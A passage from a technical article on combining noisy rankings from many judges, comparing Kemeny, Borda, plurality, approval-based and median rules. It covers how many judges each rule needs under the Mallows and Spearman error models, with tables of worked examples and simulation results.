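The growth is logarithmic because adding items doesn't change how reliably a judge orders two neighbors. It only adds pairs that could be put in the wrong order, while each extra judge reduces every pair's chance of error by a roughly constant factor. The number of judges sufficient for the guarantee rises from 123 to 208 with 100 items and to 291 with 1,000.

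### What no rule can beat

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that no rule can improve on this rate of growth. Any true ranking has m−1 others that differ from it by one swap of neighbors, and these are hard to tell apart from it. A judge's ranking is at most one step further from the true ranking than from any of these alternatives. It is therefore at least φ times as probable under the true ranking as under the alternative, and a whole profile of n rankings is at least φ^n times as probable.

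Now suppose a rule returns the right answer with probability at least 1−ε in every case. It returns each alternative at least that often when the alternative is true, so it must also return it by mistake with probability at least φ^n · (1−ε). The m−1 mistakes together cannot have a probability above ε, which gives

φ^n · (m−1) · (1−ε) ≤ ε.

Solving for n gives a lower bound on the number of judges of order ln(m/ε). In the example, the inequality requires only eight judges, far fewer than 55, but both numbers grow at the same logarithmic rate as items are added. *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) finds that a logarithmic number of judges is also necessary and sufficient in a more general model, where some items are harder to place than others.

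The Kemeny rule is optimal in a stronger sense. If it breaks ties at random, no other rule needs fewer judges, for any number of items and any ε. The Kemeny ranking is also the most likely one, but that alone does not make the rule optimal. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a different error model in which the rule that picks the most likely ranking needs more judges than another rule.

Under the Mallows model, symmetry ensures that no rule has a better worst-case success rate than the Kemeny rule. When a rule's chances of success are added up over all m! possible true rankings, each profile contributes at most its probability under the ranking that makes it most likely. The Kemeny rule always chooses such a ranking, so its average success rate is the highest possible. Because the model treats all items alike, the Kemeny rule also succeeds equally often whichever ranking is true, so its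 worst case equals its average. Any other rule's worst case is at most its own average, which is no higher than Kemeny's.

### Why plurality needs so many

Plurality can order two items only if judges put them first. The item in true position i comes first with probability

φ^(i−1) / (1+φ+…+φ^(m−1)).

In the ten-item example, the chance that a judge ranks an item first is 512/1,023 for the best item and halves at each step down, to 2/1,023 for the ninth item and 1/1,023 for the tenth. With 123 judges, more than enough for Kemeny, there is a 70% chance that no judge ranks either of the last two items first, which leaves them tied at zero.

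No method of breaking ties would help when neither item has any first places, because the other items' first places are equally probable whichever of the two is better. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to prove that plurality needs at least on the order of (1/φ)^m judges for any ε up to 1/4.

When a judge puts one of the last two items first, it is the better one two-thirds of the time. Judges order any pair of true neighbors correctly just as often, so these first places are not especially good evidence. Plurality needs about 26 of them to separate the pair reliably. Only three judges in 1,023 provide one, so the panel would need roughly 9,000 judges.

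Plurality has trouble mostly at the bottom of the ranking. In this example, it needs only a few dozen judges to find the best item. Veto easily separates the last two items but has trouble at the top, because the best item comes last in only one ranking in 1,023. Both rules also have difficulty ordering pairs in the middle of a long ranking.

### Approving a fixed number of items

One compromise is to ask each judge to approve their top k items and to rank the items by number of approvals. Plurality is the case k = 1, and veto is the case k = m−1. Caragiannis and Micha (2017) prove in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* that, for every k, the rule needs at least φ^(1−m/2)/4 judges to succeed three quarters of the time, so the number of judges needed grows exponentially with m.

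A judge's approvals help to order two items only if the judge approves exactly one of them, so the cutoff has to fall between them. If k is at most m/2, the last two items are far below the cutoff, and a judge approves either of them with probability at most 2φ^(m−1−k), which is tiny when there are many items. If k is larger than m/2, nearly every judge approves both of the top two. A cutoff in the middle is the best compromise, and it halves the exponent compared with plurality.

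For ten items with φ = 1/2, the theorem only requires at least four judges. The requirement is much larger for long rankings. With 50 items and judges who get a single comparison right 75% of the time (φ = 1/3), it is about 70 billion judges.

Caragiannis and Micha also offer a remedy that is almost as easy for the judges. Each judge approves their top k items, with k drawn at random from 1 to m−1 for each judge. The number of judges needed is then at most of order m² · ln(m/ε) for a given error rate. This works because a judge approves the item in position j with probability (m−j)/(m−1), which is proportional to its Borda points, so random approval is in effect a Borda count with extra noise.

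In simulations with 50 items, random approval reached 90% accuracy with far fewer judges than the proof requires to guarantee success.

| Chance of getting one comparison right | Judges needed in simulations | Judges required by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | about 37,000 |
| 75% | 800 | about 120,000 |
| 60% | 2,250 | about 750,000 |

Spreading the numbers of items to approve evenly among the judges, instead of drawing them at random, worked considerably better with the most accurate judges and made no real difference with the others. Caragiannis and Micha warn that an even split could go wrong if judges differ in skill. The best judges might all be asked to approve very few items or nearly all of them, and would then give no information about the middle of the ranking.

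### The Borda count

Borda uses every position, so it doesn't depend on rare events as plurality does. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Borda needs at most on the order of m² · ln(m/ε) judges. Their theorem covers any scoring rule that gives fewer points to each lower position, but the bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest drops in points between adjacent positions. Borda's drops are all equal, so it has the smallest bound of these rules.

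The argument resembles the one for majorities, except that only neighbors in the true ranking matter. If each item's total is higher than the next one's, all the totals are in the right order, since totals cannot form a cycle. One judge's expected difference in Borda points between two neighbors is at least δ, or 1/3 in the example. But the actual difference can range from −9 to 9, and Hoeffding's inequality takes only that range into account. Applying it to the nine neighboring pairs guarantees that 7,572 judges are enough.

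The factor m² comes entirely from this range. The inequality allows for judges who often put one neighbor at the top and the other at the bottom, but such rankings are extremely rare under the Mallows model. In the example, a judge puts two true neighbors only two or three places apart on average.

Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, prove that an item lands i or more places from its true position with probability less than 2φ^i/(1−φ). With φ = 1/2, the chance of being ten or more places off is under 0.4%, whether there are 20 items or 20,000. This is because a judge's ranking can be built by inserting the items one at a time, from the truly best to the truly worst. The chance that an item jumps ahead of exactly i earlier ones is at most φ^i, and items inserted later can only push it down. Inserting the items from worst to best bounds the chance of falling in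 the same way.

Averaging over judges reduces these errors further, while the average positions of neighbors stay a fixed distance apart. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024) calculate that distance in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*. An item's average position is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that a judge puts each other item above it. Nearly all the terms cancel when this sum is subtracted from the next item's, and the difference is at least δ. In the example, the difference ranges from 0.66 at the two ends to 0.87 in the middle.

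The chance that Borda reverses two neighbors therefore falls exponentially with the number of judges, at a rate that depends on φ but has a lower bound independent of m. As with majorities, more items require more judges only because there are more pairs to order correctly. Sima and colleagues conclude that for any fixed φ below 1, Borda needs only on the order of ln(m/ε) judges, the same growth rate as the Kemeny rule.

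Their result shows how the number of judges needed grows with the number of items, but its constants are too large to be useful for planning a panel. For the ten-item example, their formula requires roughly 8 million judges, a thousand times more than the older guarantee. It requires fewer judges than the older guarantee only once there are several hundred items.

The next table gives more informative, direct estimates of how many judges each rule needs when φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, assuming random tie-breaking. The Kemeny figures use the binomial distribution, and the others use normal approximations.

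| Rule | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 55 | 67 |
| Borda | 80 | 100 |
| Approving the top half | 400 | 12,000 |
| Plurality | 9,000 | 9 million |

Borda needs about 50% more judges than Kemeny because of how it weights their opinions. If A and B are adjacent in the true ranking, swapping them in a judge's ranking changes its Kendall tau distance from the true ranking by exactly 1, however far apart the judge put them. A judge who puts A five places above B is therefore no more likely to be right about that pair than one who puts A immediately above B. Borda gives the first judge five times as much weight, which adds noise but no information. A majority count weights the two judges equally.

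In return, Borda is much easier to compute, and it can help to find the Kemeny ranking. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, but Braverman and Mossel show that it is usually manageable when the judges' rankings come from a Mallows model. With high probability, every item's place in the Borda ranking is close to its place in the Kemeny ranking, so their algorithm starts from the Borda ranking and searches only small rearrangements of it. With more judges, the rearrangements it has to consider are smaller, and its running time gets closer to linear in the number of items.

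*Efficient Rank Aggregation via Lehmer Codes* (2017) describes another rule with logarithmic growth. The rule starts from a fixed reference order. For each item, it counts how many of the items earlier in that order a judge put below it, then takes the median count across judges. Unlike Borda's, its guarantee holds only for φ below 1/2. It requires 2/(1−2φ)² · ln(2m/ε) judges, which grows without limit as φ approaches 1/2. In simulations by Sima and colleagues, who split the rankings among ten separate data holders, a version of this rule did about as well as Borda when the reference order was the true ranking, but much worse with other true rankings.

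### How the error rate changes the numbers

For rules that follow the majorities, the guarantee is proportional to 1/δ², or (1+φ)²/(1−φ)². With ten items and ε = 0.05, it rises steeply as judges get worse:

| φ | Chance of ordering true neighbors correctly | Judges that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 123 |
| 0.7 | 59% | 437 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 4,912 |

Mao and Wu prove that this steep rise is unavoidable for a fixed number of items. Even the best possible rule needs on the order of 1/(1−φ)² judges as φ approaches 1, so halving the distance between φ and 1 roughly quadruples the panel. The lower bound from Caragiannis and colleagues grows only like 1/(1−φ), which alone would not rule out a method that needs fewer judges. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, find a similar upper bound when judges rank only some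 of the items, but it applies to the number of judges who compare each pair rather than to the size of the panel.

The number of judges required by the published guarantee for Borda grows even faster, roughly like 1/(1−φ)⁴. This bound is probably loose. In a long ranking, the typical error in an item's position grows like 1/(1−φ), while the average positions of neighboring items remain at least about half a place apart. That suggests Borda needs on the order of 1/(1−φ)² judges, as the Kemeny rule does.

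With plurality, by contrast, more accurate judges can make it harder to recover the full order. With ten items and φ = 0.9, one of the last two items comes first in about one ranking in eight. With φ = 0.5 this happens in one ranking in 341, and with φ = 0.3 in about one in 16,700. If the judges made no errors, they would all put the same item first, and plurality could not order the other nine. Approving a fixed number of items has the same problem, because perfect judges would all approve the same set.

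An organizer needs at least a rough estimate of φ to use any of these figures. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that when the true ranking is known, for instance from a set of test items, even one judge's ranking gives an estimate of φ with an error of order 1/√m. A single ranking of ten items is too short for a precise estimate, but several judges' rankings can be combined.

The logarithmic results also depend on holding φ fixed while the number of items grows. As Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) point out in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, this assumption makes judges more accurate as items are added. With φ = 1/2, a judge gets 16% of the pairs wrong when there are ten items but only 2% when there are 100. Holding φ fixed amounts to adding each new item below all the existing ones, where judges can easily tell it apart from most of them.

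If the new items instead vary randomly in quality, they fall among the old ones and make neighbors harder to distinguish. One way to represent this is to hold the share of wrong pairs constant, which requires 1−φ to shrink in proportion to 1/m. With 100 items, keeping the share at 16% means raising φ to about 0.91. The guarantee for rules that follow the majorities then requires about 9,400 judges instead of 208, and the number required grows like m² · ln m. Boehmer and colleagues find that this second version of the model better fits the real rankings they examined.

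## When points are enough, and which points to give

Discarding a detail of the judges' rankings reduces accuracy only if that detail helps distinguish between possible true rankings, which depends on how judges make mistakes. For example, Borda gives extra weight to a judge who puts two items far apart. That extra weight adds only noise under the Mallows model, but the size of the gap is good evidence under other error models.

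A summary of the data is a *sufficient statistic* if, under a given error model, it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. Here the data are the submitted rankings and the unknown quantity is the true ranking. If a sufficient statistic has the same value for two sets of submitted rankings, each candidate for the true ranking is as probable given one set as given the other, so the discarded details cannot improve a guess.

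### Three ways to measure a judge's error

Suppose a judge submits a ranking with probability proportional to φ^d, where d is that ranking's distance from the true ranking. The most likely true ranking is then the one with the smallest total distance from the submitted rankings. The information a panel needs from the submitted rankings depends on how the model measures distance.

In the Mallows model, d is the Kendall tau distance, so D is the number of times a judge disagrees with the candidate ranking about a pair. This total is a sum of pairwise counts, so those counts are sufficient. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, prove the same for a broader family of models that includes this one.

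If d is the footrule distance, which sums the absolute differences between each item's submitted and true positions, each judge adds one term per item to the log-likelihood, and that term depends only on where the judge put the item. The position matrix is therefore sufficient, but the pairwise counts are not.

The *Spearman distance* adds up the squares of those differences instead. Let r(a) be item a's position in a judge's ranking and t(a) its position in the candidate ranking. Expanding the squares gives

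Σ (r(a) − t(a))² = Σ r(a)² + Σ t(a)² − 2 Σ r(a)·t(a).

Every ranking uses each position from 1 to m exactly once, so Σ r(a)² and Σ t(a)² both equal 1² + 2² + … + m², whatever the rankings are. Adding up over all n judges gives

D = constant − 2n Σ r̄(a)·t(a),

where r̄(a) is item a's average position. The judges' rankings affect D only through these averages, so the average positions are sufficient. D is smallest when the candidate lists the items in order of average position. If it put b ahead of a even though a had the better average, swapping them would reduce D by 2n · (r̄(b) − r̄(a)) · (t(a) − t(b)), which is positive. The Borda ranking is therefore the most likely true ranking.

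Mallows described this model in 1957, according to *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019). *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) notes that the model's likelihood resembles that of a normal distribution, whose average is also its most likely value.

The three measures give different results for the skating panel:

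| Candidate true ranking | Reversed pairs | Position differences | Squared position differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | **10** | **20** | 28 |
| B, A, C | 11 | 22 | **26** |
| A, B, C | 12 | **20** | 34 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 22 | 38 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 32 | 46 |
| A, C, B | 17 | 28 | 44 |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. The Kemeny ranking has the fewest reversed pairs, and the Borda ranking has the smallest squared differences. Two rankings that give skater A opposite placements tie under the footrule.

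The two three-judge panels with identical position matrices are a starker example. One submitted ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other ACB, CBA and BAC. Under the footrule and Spearman models, all six rankings remain equally likely whichever panel voted. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, each ranking the first panel submitted has a 22% chance of being true, and each of the others has an 11% chance. If the second panel voted instead, its three rankings have the 22% chances. A positional rule declares a tie for both panels, which is correct under the footrule and Spearman models but discards evidence under the Mallows model.

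The choice of model also affects what is easy to compute. The Mallows model has a simple formula for the constant Z, but finding its most likely ranking is NP-hard. In the Spearman model, which uses squared differences, sorting is enough to find the most likely ranking, but Z is hard to compute for long rankings. *MSmix* (2024) describes software that fits the Spearman model by approximating Z. A panel can find the ranking without Z, but needs Z to estimate φ and so judge how reliable the result is.

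### When is Borda's weighting right?

The Spearman model describes a judge quite similar to Condorcet's. The sum of squared differences in rank is always twice the sum, over all reversed pairs, of how far apart the two items are in the true ranking. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C and a judge submits B, C, A. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. The reversed pairs are A and B, one place apart, and A and C, two places apart, so their distances add up to 3.

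So the judge follows Condorcet's procedure, except that the odds of getting a comparison right are multiplied by the same factor for each extra place between the items. If the odds are 2 to 1 for neighbors, they are 4 to 1 for items two places apart and 32 to 1 for items five places apart:

| Places apart in the true ranking | Chance of a correct comparison, Mallows | Chance of a correct comparison, Spearman |
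|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% |

The Mallows model treats every comparison as equally hard, which is one of its least realistic features. Truchon's *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* relates Borda to models without this assumption, in which accuracy grows with the distance between the items.

Under the Spearman model, the size of the gap between two items in a judge's ranking is also informative about their true order. If A and B are adjacent in the true ranking and a judge who puts A immediately above B has 2 to 1 odds of being right, a judge who puts A five places above B has 32 to 1 odds. On a logarithmic scale, that is five times as much evidence, and Borda gives it five times as much weight. No rule needs fewer judges than Borda under this model, by the same symmetry argument that shows the Kemeny rule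 is optimal under the Mallows model.

Real errors may not follow either pattern. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) uses the rankings to estimate the exponent on position differences, rather than fixing it at 1 or 2, and proves that the estimated ranking converges to the true one. The position matrix is sufficient for any exponent, but average positions can replace it only when the exponent is 2.

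Averages are also not sufficient if some judges are better than others. Under the Spearman model, each judge's points should be weighted in proportion to that judge's log(1/φ). Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, derive similar weights for judges who have seen different amounts of evidence about each item. Organizers can use such weights only if they know something about the judges beyond their rankings.

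### An error model for every scoring rule

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) asked which common rules return the most likely answer under some error model, requiring only that judges err independently and with the same probabilities. They proved that every scoring rule does, whether the goal is to find the best item or the full ranking.

The proof builds the error model from the points. To find the best item, suppose that when w is truly best, a judge gives each ranking with probability proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points w earns from that ranking. Multiplying these probabilities across judges gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to w's total points, so the item with the highest total is the most likely to be best.

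A scoring rule returns the most likely true ranking of all m items under the following model of judges' errors. The truly best item has the number m, the next best m−1, and so on down to 1 for the worst. The probability of a judge's ranking is proportional to the product of these numbers, each raised to the power of the points the item earns from that judge. For the whole panel, the exponents are the items' total points. The product is largest when the item with the highest total has the largest number, the item with the next highest total has the next largest, and so on, which is the order the scoring rule gives.

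The next table applies this construction to three rules when the true ranking is A, B, C, with the Mallows model for comparison.

| Submitted ranking | Plurality's model | Borda's model | Veto's model | Mallows, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% | 38% | 27% | 38% |
| A, C, B | 25% | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| B, A, C | 17% | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| B, C, A | 17% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 8% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
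| C, B, A | 8% | 4% | 9% | 5% |

Borda's model looks reasonable. In plurality's model, a judge has some ability to pick the best item but orders the other two at random. Voters who think only about their favorite might behave like this, but a skating judge who can recognize the best performance should have some idea which of the others was worse. Veto's model assumes a judge who can spot the worst item but cannot tell the other two apart.

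The theorem is therefore weak support for any particular rule. Conitzer and Sandholm ask how reasonable their models are, and suggest using them to expose a rule's assumptions and improve on those assumptions. They also show that without the independence requirement every rule would qualify, because one could assume that judges never submit a profile on which the rule fails.

In their construction, if A and B are neighbors in the true ranking, the difference between the points a judge gives them is proportional to the strength of the evidence that A is better. An organizer who gives 5 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third is therefore assuming that placing A first and B second is three times as strong evidence for A as placing A second and B third.

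No set of points can express the Mallows model in this way, because in that model it doesn't matter how far apart a judge places two items that are neighbors in the true ranking. If first place is worth one point more than second, and second one more than third, first must be worth two more than third rather than one, so with three or more items some of the weights have to be wrong.

Some rules fail Conitzer and Sandholm's requirement altogether. If the same answer is the most likely one given each of two panels' rankings, it must also be the most likely given both panels' rankings together, because the probabilities multiply. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the item with the fewest first places, can violate this when the aim is to find the best item. Suppose that on a 13-judge panel, six judges rank the items BAC, four rank them ABC and three rank them CAB. C is removed first,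 and A then beats B by 7 to 6. A second panel is identical except that B and C trade places, so A wins again. When the panels are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is removed first.

Copeland's method and ranked pairs also don't always return the most likely winner or ranking. Yet under the Mallows model, both need only about as many judges as the Kemeny rule to recover the true ranking.

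### Why Borda suits very poor judges

Borda can be the best rule even under the Mallows model if the panel wants something other than the full ranking. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, Procaccia, Reddi and Shah use the example of EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules. A laboratory can synthesize only a few, so the aim is to choose the set of k designs most likely to include the best one.

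For any given numbers of judges and items, the k items with the highest Borda scores are provably the optimal choice once φ is close enough to 1. To see why, let φ = 1 − ε, so that φ^D is close to 1 − εD when ε is tiny. The chance that item a is best comes from adding this up over all (m−1)! rankings with a at the top.

Take any pair that does not include a. Half of these rankings put one of the two items higher and half put the other higher, so the pair adds the same amount to the total however the judges voted on it. For a pair that does include a, all of the rankings put a higher, so the judges' votes do matter. Up to a constant factor, what remains is

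chance that a is best ≈ constant + ε · (number of times a judge preferred a to a rival),

and the number in parentheses is a's Borda score. The cyclic part of the pairwise counts, which Borda ignores, cancels out.

The same method is optimal for identifying the top k items as a set. If the panel must also put them in the correct order, the optimal score at high noise is the sum of the items' Borda scores minus the number of times a judge disagrees with the proposed order among them. This is the Borda count when k = 1 and the Kemeny rule when k = m.

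In the skating panel example, the best answer depends on what the federation has to decide. Suppose φ = 0.9 and it wants to send the two best skaters to a championship. The top two are A and B with probability 40%, and B and C with probability 37%, so it should send A and B, as Borda recommends. But if it has to announce first and second place, its best guess is B followed by C, as in the Kemeny ranking. When the judges are more accurate, with φ below about 0.68, B and C are also the most likely top two.

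The published proof covers only judges much worse than these. It requires φ to exceed 1 − 2^(−n·m(m−1)/2), a condition no real panel could meet. The skating panel would need a φ within one hundred-millionth of 1, and a panel of ten judges ranking ten items would need one within 2^(−450) of 1.

Simulations are better evidence for practical use. With ten items and ten judges, each with a 55% chance of getting a single comparison right (φ = 0.82), the top k items by Borda score included the best item clearly more often than those chosen by the Kemeny rule, plurality or approval of k items. Borda's success rate nearly matched an estimate of the best possible rate. When the chance of a correct comparison was 60%, Borda's lead was smaller because most methods did well.

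### How quickly a scoring rule learns

If an organizer has decided to use points, the remaining question is which ones. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, compare scoring rules by how quickly the chance of error falls as judges join. For two items i and j, where i has the higher expected score, let X be the points that a judge gives to i minus the points the same judge gives to j. The *learning rate* for the pair is

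r = −log (minimum over z of E[exp(zX)]),

where E stands for the expected value. The chance of ordering the pair wrongly after n judges is at most exp(−rn), and for large panels it falls at essentially this rate. A rule's overall rate is that of its slowest relevant pair.

For rules that ask judges to approve their top k items, the formula becomes

r = −log (1 − (√p − √q)²),

where p is the chance that a judge approves only i and q the chance that the judge approves only j. In the ten-item example with φ = 1/2, plurality's rate is 0.044 for the best two items and 0.00017 for the worst two. Reducing the bound on the error by a factor of e, or about 2.7, takes 23 more judges at the top of the ranking and about 6,000 at the bottom.

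A set of points works well if it rewards positions that good items often reach and worse ones rarely do. Garg and colleagues found an example in a 2016 participatory budgeting election in Boston, where residents voted on which public projects to fund. They resampled the ballots to see how often 400 votes would identify the project that won the full count. Counting only first choices failed 20% of the time, while counting the top two or top three failed 0.1% of the time. The winner was often second or third on a ballot, and the runner-up was often outside the top three.

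Caragiannis and Micha showed that drawing the number of approvals at random for each judge greatly improves on a fixed number when the goal is a full ranking. But for any random mixture of scoring rules, using the mixture's average points for every judge learns at least as quickly, because the exponential function in the formula is convex and averaging the points first cannot raise the expected value. The average of all the approval rules from 1 to m−1 is the Borda count, so Borda learns at least as fast as random approval under any error model in which the comparison makes sense.

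Under the Mallows model with φ close to 1, one can calculate which points are best. The chance that a judge puts an item at a given position then changes by equal steps from each position to the next, so equally spaced points fit it best. Any other scoring rule's learning rate is Borda's rate multiplied by the squared correlation between the two rules' points. For ten items, this gives:

| Rule | Learning rate relative to Borda | Judges needed relative to Borda |
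|---|---|---|
| Approving the top half | 76% | 1.3 times as many |
| Harmonic | 65% | 1.5 times as many |
| Plurality or veto | 27% | 3.7 times as many |

These penalties are much smaller than those at φ = 1/2, where plurality needed over a hundred times as many judges as Borda to recover the full order.

When noise is high, the rate for approving k of m items is proportional to k(m−k), which is largest when k is half of m. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern numerically. With 50 items and φ = 0.999, asking judges to approve 25 is best even if the goal is to find a single winner, while approving one is best for φ up to about 0.5. The real elections they studied behaved most like simulated ones with φ between 0.8 and 0.9, and they conclude that organizers usually ask for too few approvals. In the budgeting elections they helped run, voters typically approved four or five of 15 to 20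 projects, although six to ten might win funding.

These comparisons require every scoring rule to reach the same result with enough judges. For a full ranking, that happens only if better items appear in judges' top k more often than worse ones for every k below m. None of the elections in the data met this condition exactly, although similar rules usually agreed. On average, 92% of the top four items under plurality were also in the top four when voters approved two. The learning rate measures how quickly a rule approaches the result it would give with unlimited judges, so in an election with no independent standard of quality, a fast rule may only reach a bad result sooner.

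### Fitting the points to known answers

An organizer who already knows part of the true ranking can choose points that reproduce it. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, study this for crowdsourcing, where each judge ranks only a few of many items. Each pair whose order is known gives one linear inequality. If a finishes ahead of b in truth, the points must satisfy

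Σ (X(a, r) − X(b, r)) · (points for position r) > 0.

The aim is to satisfy as many inequalities as possible or, if some pairs matter more than others, to maximize the total weight of the inequalities satisfied. In one example, ten judges each rank four of seven items, and five known pairs have a total weight of 12. No set of points satisfies all five inequalities. Points of 4, 4, 1 and 0 satisfy inequalities with a total weight of 10, the maximum possible, compared with 9 for approving the top three, 8 for plurality and 7 for Borda.

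Finding the best points is hard in general. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing more than 23/24 of the maximum is NP-hard when judges may rank any number of items. A much simpler method is to try every approval rule and keep the best. Any scoring rule's totals are weighted sums of the approval rules' totals, so at least one approval rule correctly orders each pair that the scoring rule does. If each judge ranks d items, there are d approval rules, and the best of them always achieves at least 1/d of the maximum.

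Results from real judges came much closer to the maximum than this guarantee. At a technology exhibition in Patras, Greece, 392 visitors each ranked six of 48 countries by population and six of 36 cities by cost of living. The table shows how many pairs each rule put in the correct order.

| Rule | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted points | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| Harmonic | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Borda | 80.0% | 82.1% |
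| Best approval rule | 79.4% | 80.5% |

Fitted points beat Borda by less than two percentage points. An organizer who knew only some of the answers would probably gain less on the others, because the researchers fitted the points to the same pairs they used to measure success. The best points for the countries were 1, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, which resemble the harmonic rule. For the cities they were 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.24 and 0.

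In repeated simulations, the best points varied widely from run to run, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many sets of points evidently perform almost equally well, so there is little reason to search for the exact optimum. Borda also did better than the harmonic rule in the simulations but worse on the real data, so an idealized error model is not a reliable guide to such small differences.

How one uses the points can matter more than their exact values. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2023) compare sorting by total points with repeatedly choosing a winner, removing it from every ranking and rescoring the rest. They find that repeatedly choosing winners is the most suitable method for detecting the true ranking.

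Repeating plurality after removing each winner can greatly reduce the number of judges needed. Under the Mallows model, removing the truly best item leaves a smaller Mallows model with the same φ, so the next-best item now comes first about half of the time when φ = 1/2. A normal approximation suggests that repeated plurality then needs about 70 judges to recover the order of ten items 95% of the time, instead of 9,000. However, it needs the complete rankings, because the position matrix doesn't show which items move up when another is removed.

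### The strongest guarantee a scoring rule can give

All of these comparisons assume some pattern of errors or some known answers. *Distributional Rank Aggregation, and an Axiomatic Analysis* (Prasad, Pareek and Ravikumar, 2015) assumes neither. It examines how large a majority must be to guarantee that a scoring rule respects it, whatever the rest of the profile.

Suppose a share q of the judges put x above y. The worst case for x is that these judges all put x only one place higher, where the difference in points is smallest, while everyone else puts y first and x last. Call the smallest difference between adjacent positions g and the difference between first and last place G. Then x finishes ahead if q·g is greater than (1−q)·G, or equivalently if

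q > G / (G + g).

The guarantee is strongest when g is as large as possible relative to G. There are m−1 steps between first and last place, so g can be at most G/(m−1), and only equal spacing reaches that maximum. Borda is therefore the best scoring rule by this standard, with a threshold of 1 − 1/m.

| Rule | Threshold with 3 items | Threshold with 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 66.7% | 90% |
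| Harmonic | 80% | 98.8% |
| Plurality | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Even the best guarantee is weak. Suppose 89 of 100 judges rank ten items with x first and y second, while the other 11 put y first and x last. Borda gives x 801 points and y 811, so y wins even though 89 judges put x first. Plurality elects x here, but in general it offers no guarantee, because it doesn't count the preferences of judges who put neither item first.

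No rule can lower the threshold for all profiles. If m judges submit the m rotations of a single ranking (such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), all but one of them put each item above the next, and the last above the first, so the majorities form a cycle. Any combined ranking must overturn at least one of these majorities, each of which is a fraction 1 − 1/m of the judges. But the Kemeny rule overturns majorities only when they form a cycle. The 100-judge example has no cycle, so the Kemeny rule puts x first.

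## Rules that use the whole distribution of positions

A scoring rule multiplies each item's row of the position matrix by fixed points and keeps only the sum. Other rules use the item's median position, its most common position, or the place in the final ranking that best fits the row.

Suppose eleven judges rank three items. Four submit ABC, two submit BAC, three submit BCA and two submit CAB.

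| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | In the top one | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The last two columns add up each row from the left. B leads A in both of them, and A leads C in both.

### Position dominance

Caragiannis and colleagues say that item a *position-dominates* item b if, for every k below m, more judges put a in their top k than put b there. On this panel, B dominates A and A dominates C, so position dominance gives the complete order B, A, C.

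In probability theory, one random quantity *stochastically dominates* another if it is more likely to exceed a threshold, whatever that threshold is. The position a randomly chosen judge gives an item is a random quantity, so item a dominates item b if a is more likely than b to be ranked at or above a cutoff, whatever that cutoff is.

Every scoring rule respects position dominance, because its totals are weighted sums of the top-k counts, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Here the Borda scores are 14 for B, 12 for A and 7 for C. Conversely, an item that wins under all scoring rules must lead at every cutoff, because approving the top k is itself a scoring rule.

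Position dominance never forms a cycle, but it often leaves pairs undecided. On the nine-judge skating panel, B dominates C, but A neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them, which is why plurality, Borda and veto disagree only about where A ranks. A rule is *position-dominance consistent* if it returns the position-dominance order whenever that order is complete. When the order is incomplete, the rule may return any ranking.

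Under the Mallows model, the order does become complete as judges are added. Suppose a is truly better than b, and consider any cutoff k. Rankings that put both items in the top k, or neither, add equally to the two counts. Each ranking with a in the top k and b outside it can be paired with the ranking that swaps them, which is at most φ times as probable, as in the argument for pairwise majorities. A judge is therefore more likely to put a in the top k than b, and with enough judges the counts reflect this at every cutoff. In the three-item example with φ = 1/2, the chances of a place in the top two are 6/7, 5/7 and 3/7, in the same order as the chances of first place.

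All position-dominance consistent rules therefore become accurate under this model as the number of judges grows, but this result is of little use for panels of realistic size. A complete and correct dominance order requires the first-place counts to be in the right order, and that alone takes about 9,000 judges with ten items and φ = 1/2. Borda recovers the true ranking with about 80.

### Bucklin and the median position

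The *Bucklin rule* scores each item by the smallest k for which more than half of the judges put the item in their top k. With an odd number of judges, this is the item's median position. The rule sorts items from lowest score to highest. If two items share a score k, the one that more judges put in their top k goes first.

On the eleven-judge panel, an item needs six judges for a majority. A and B reach a majority only when second places are counted, and C only when third places are counted. Nine judges put B in their top two and eight put A there, so the final order is B, A, C.

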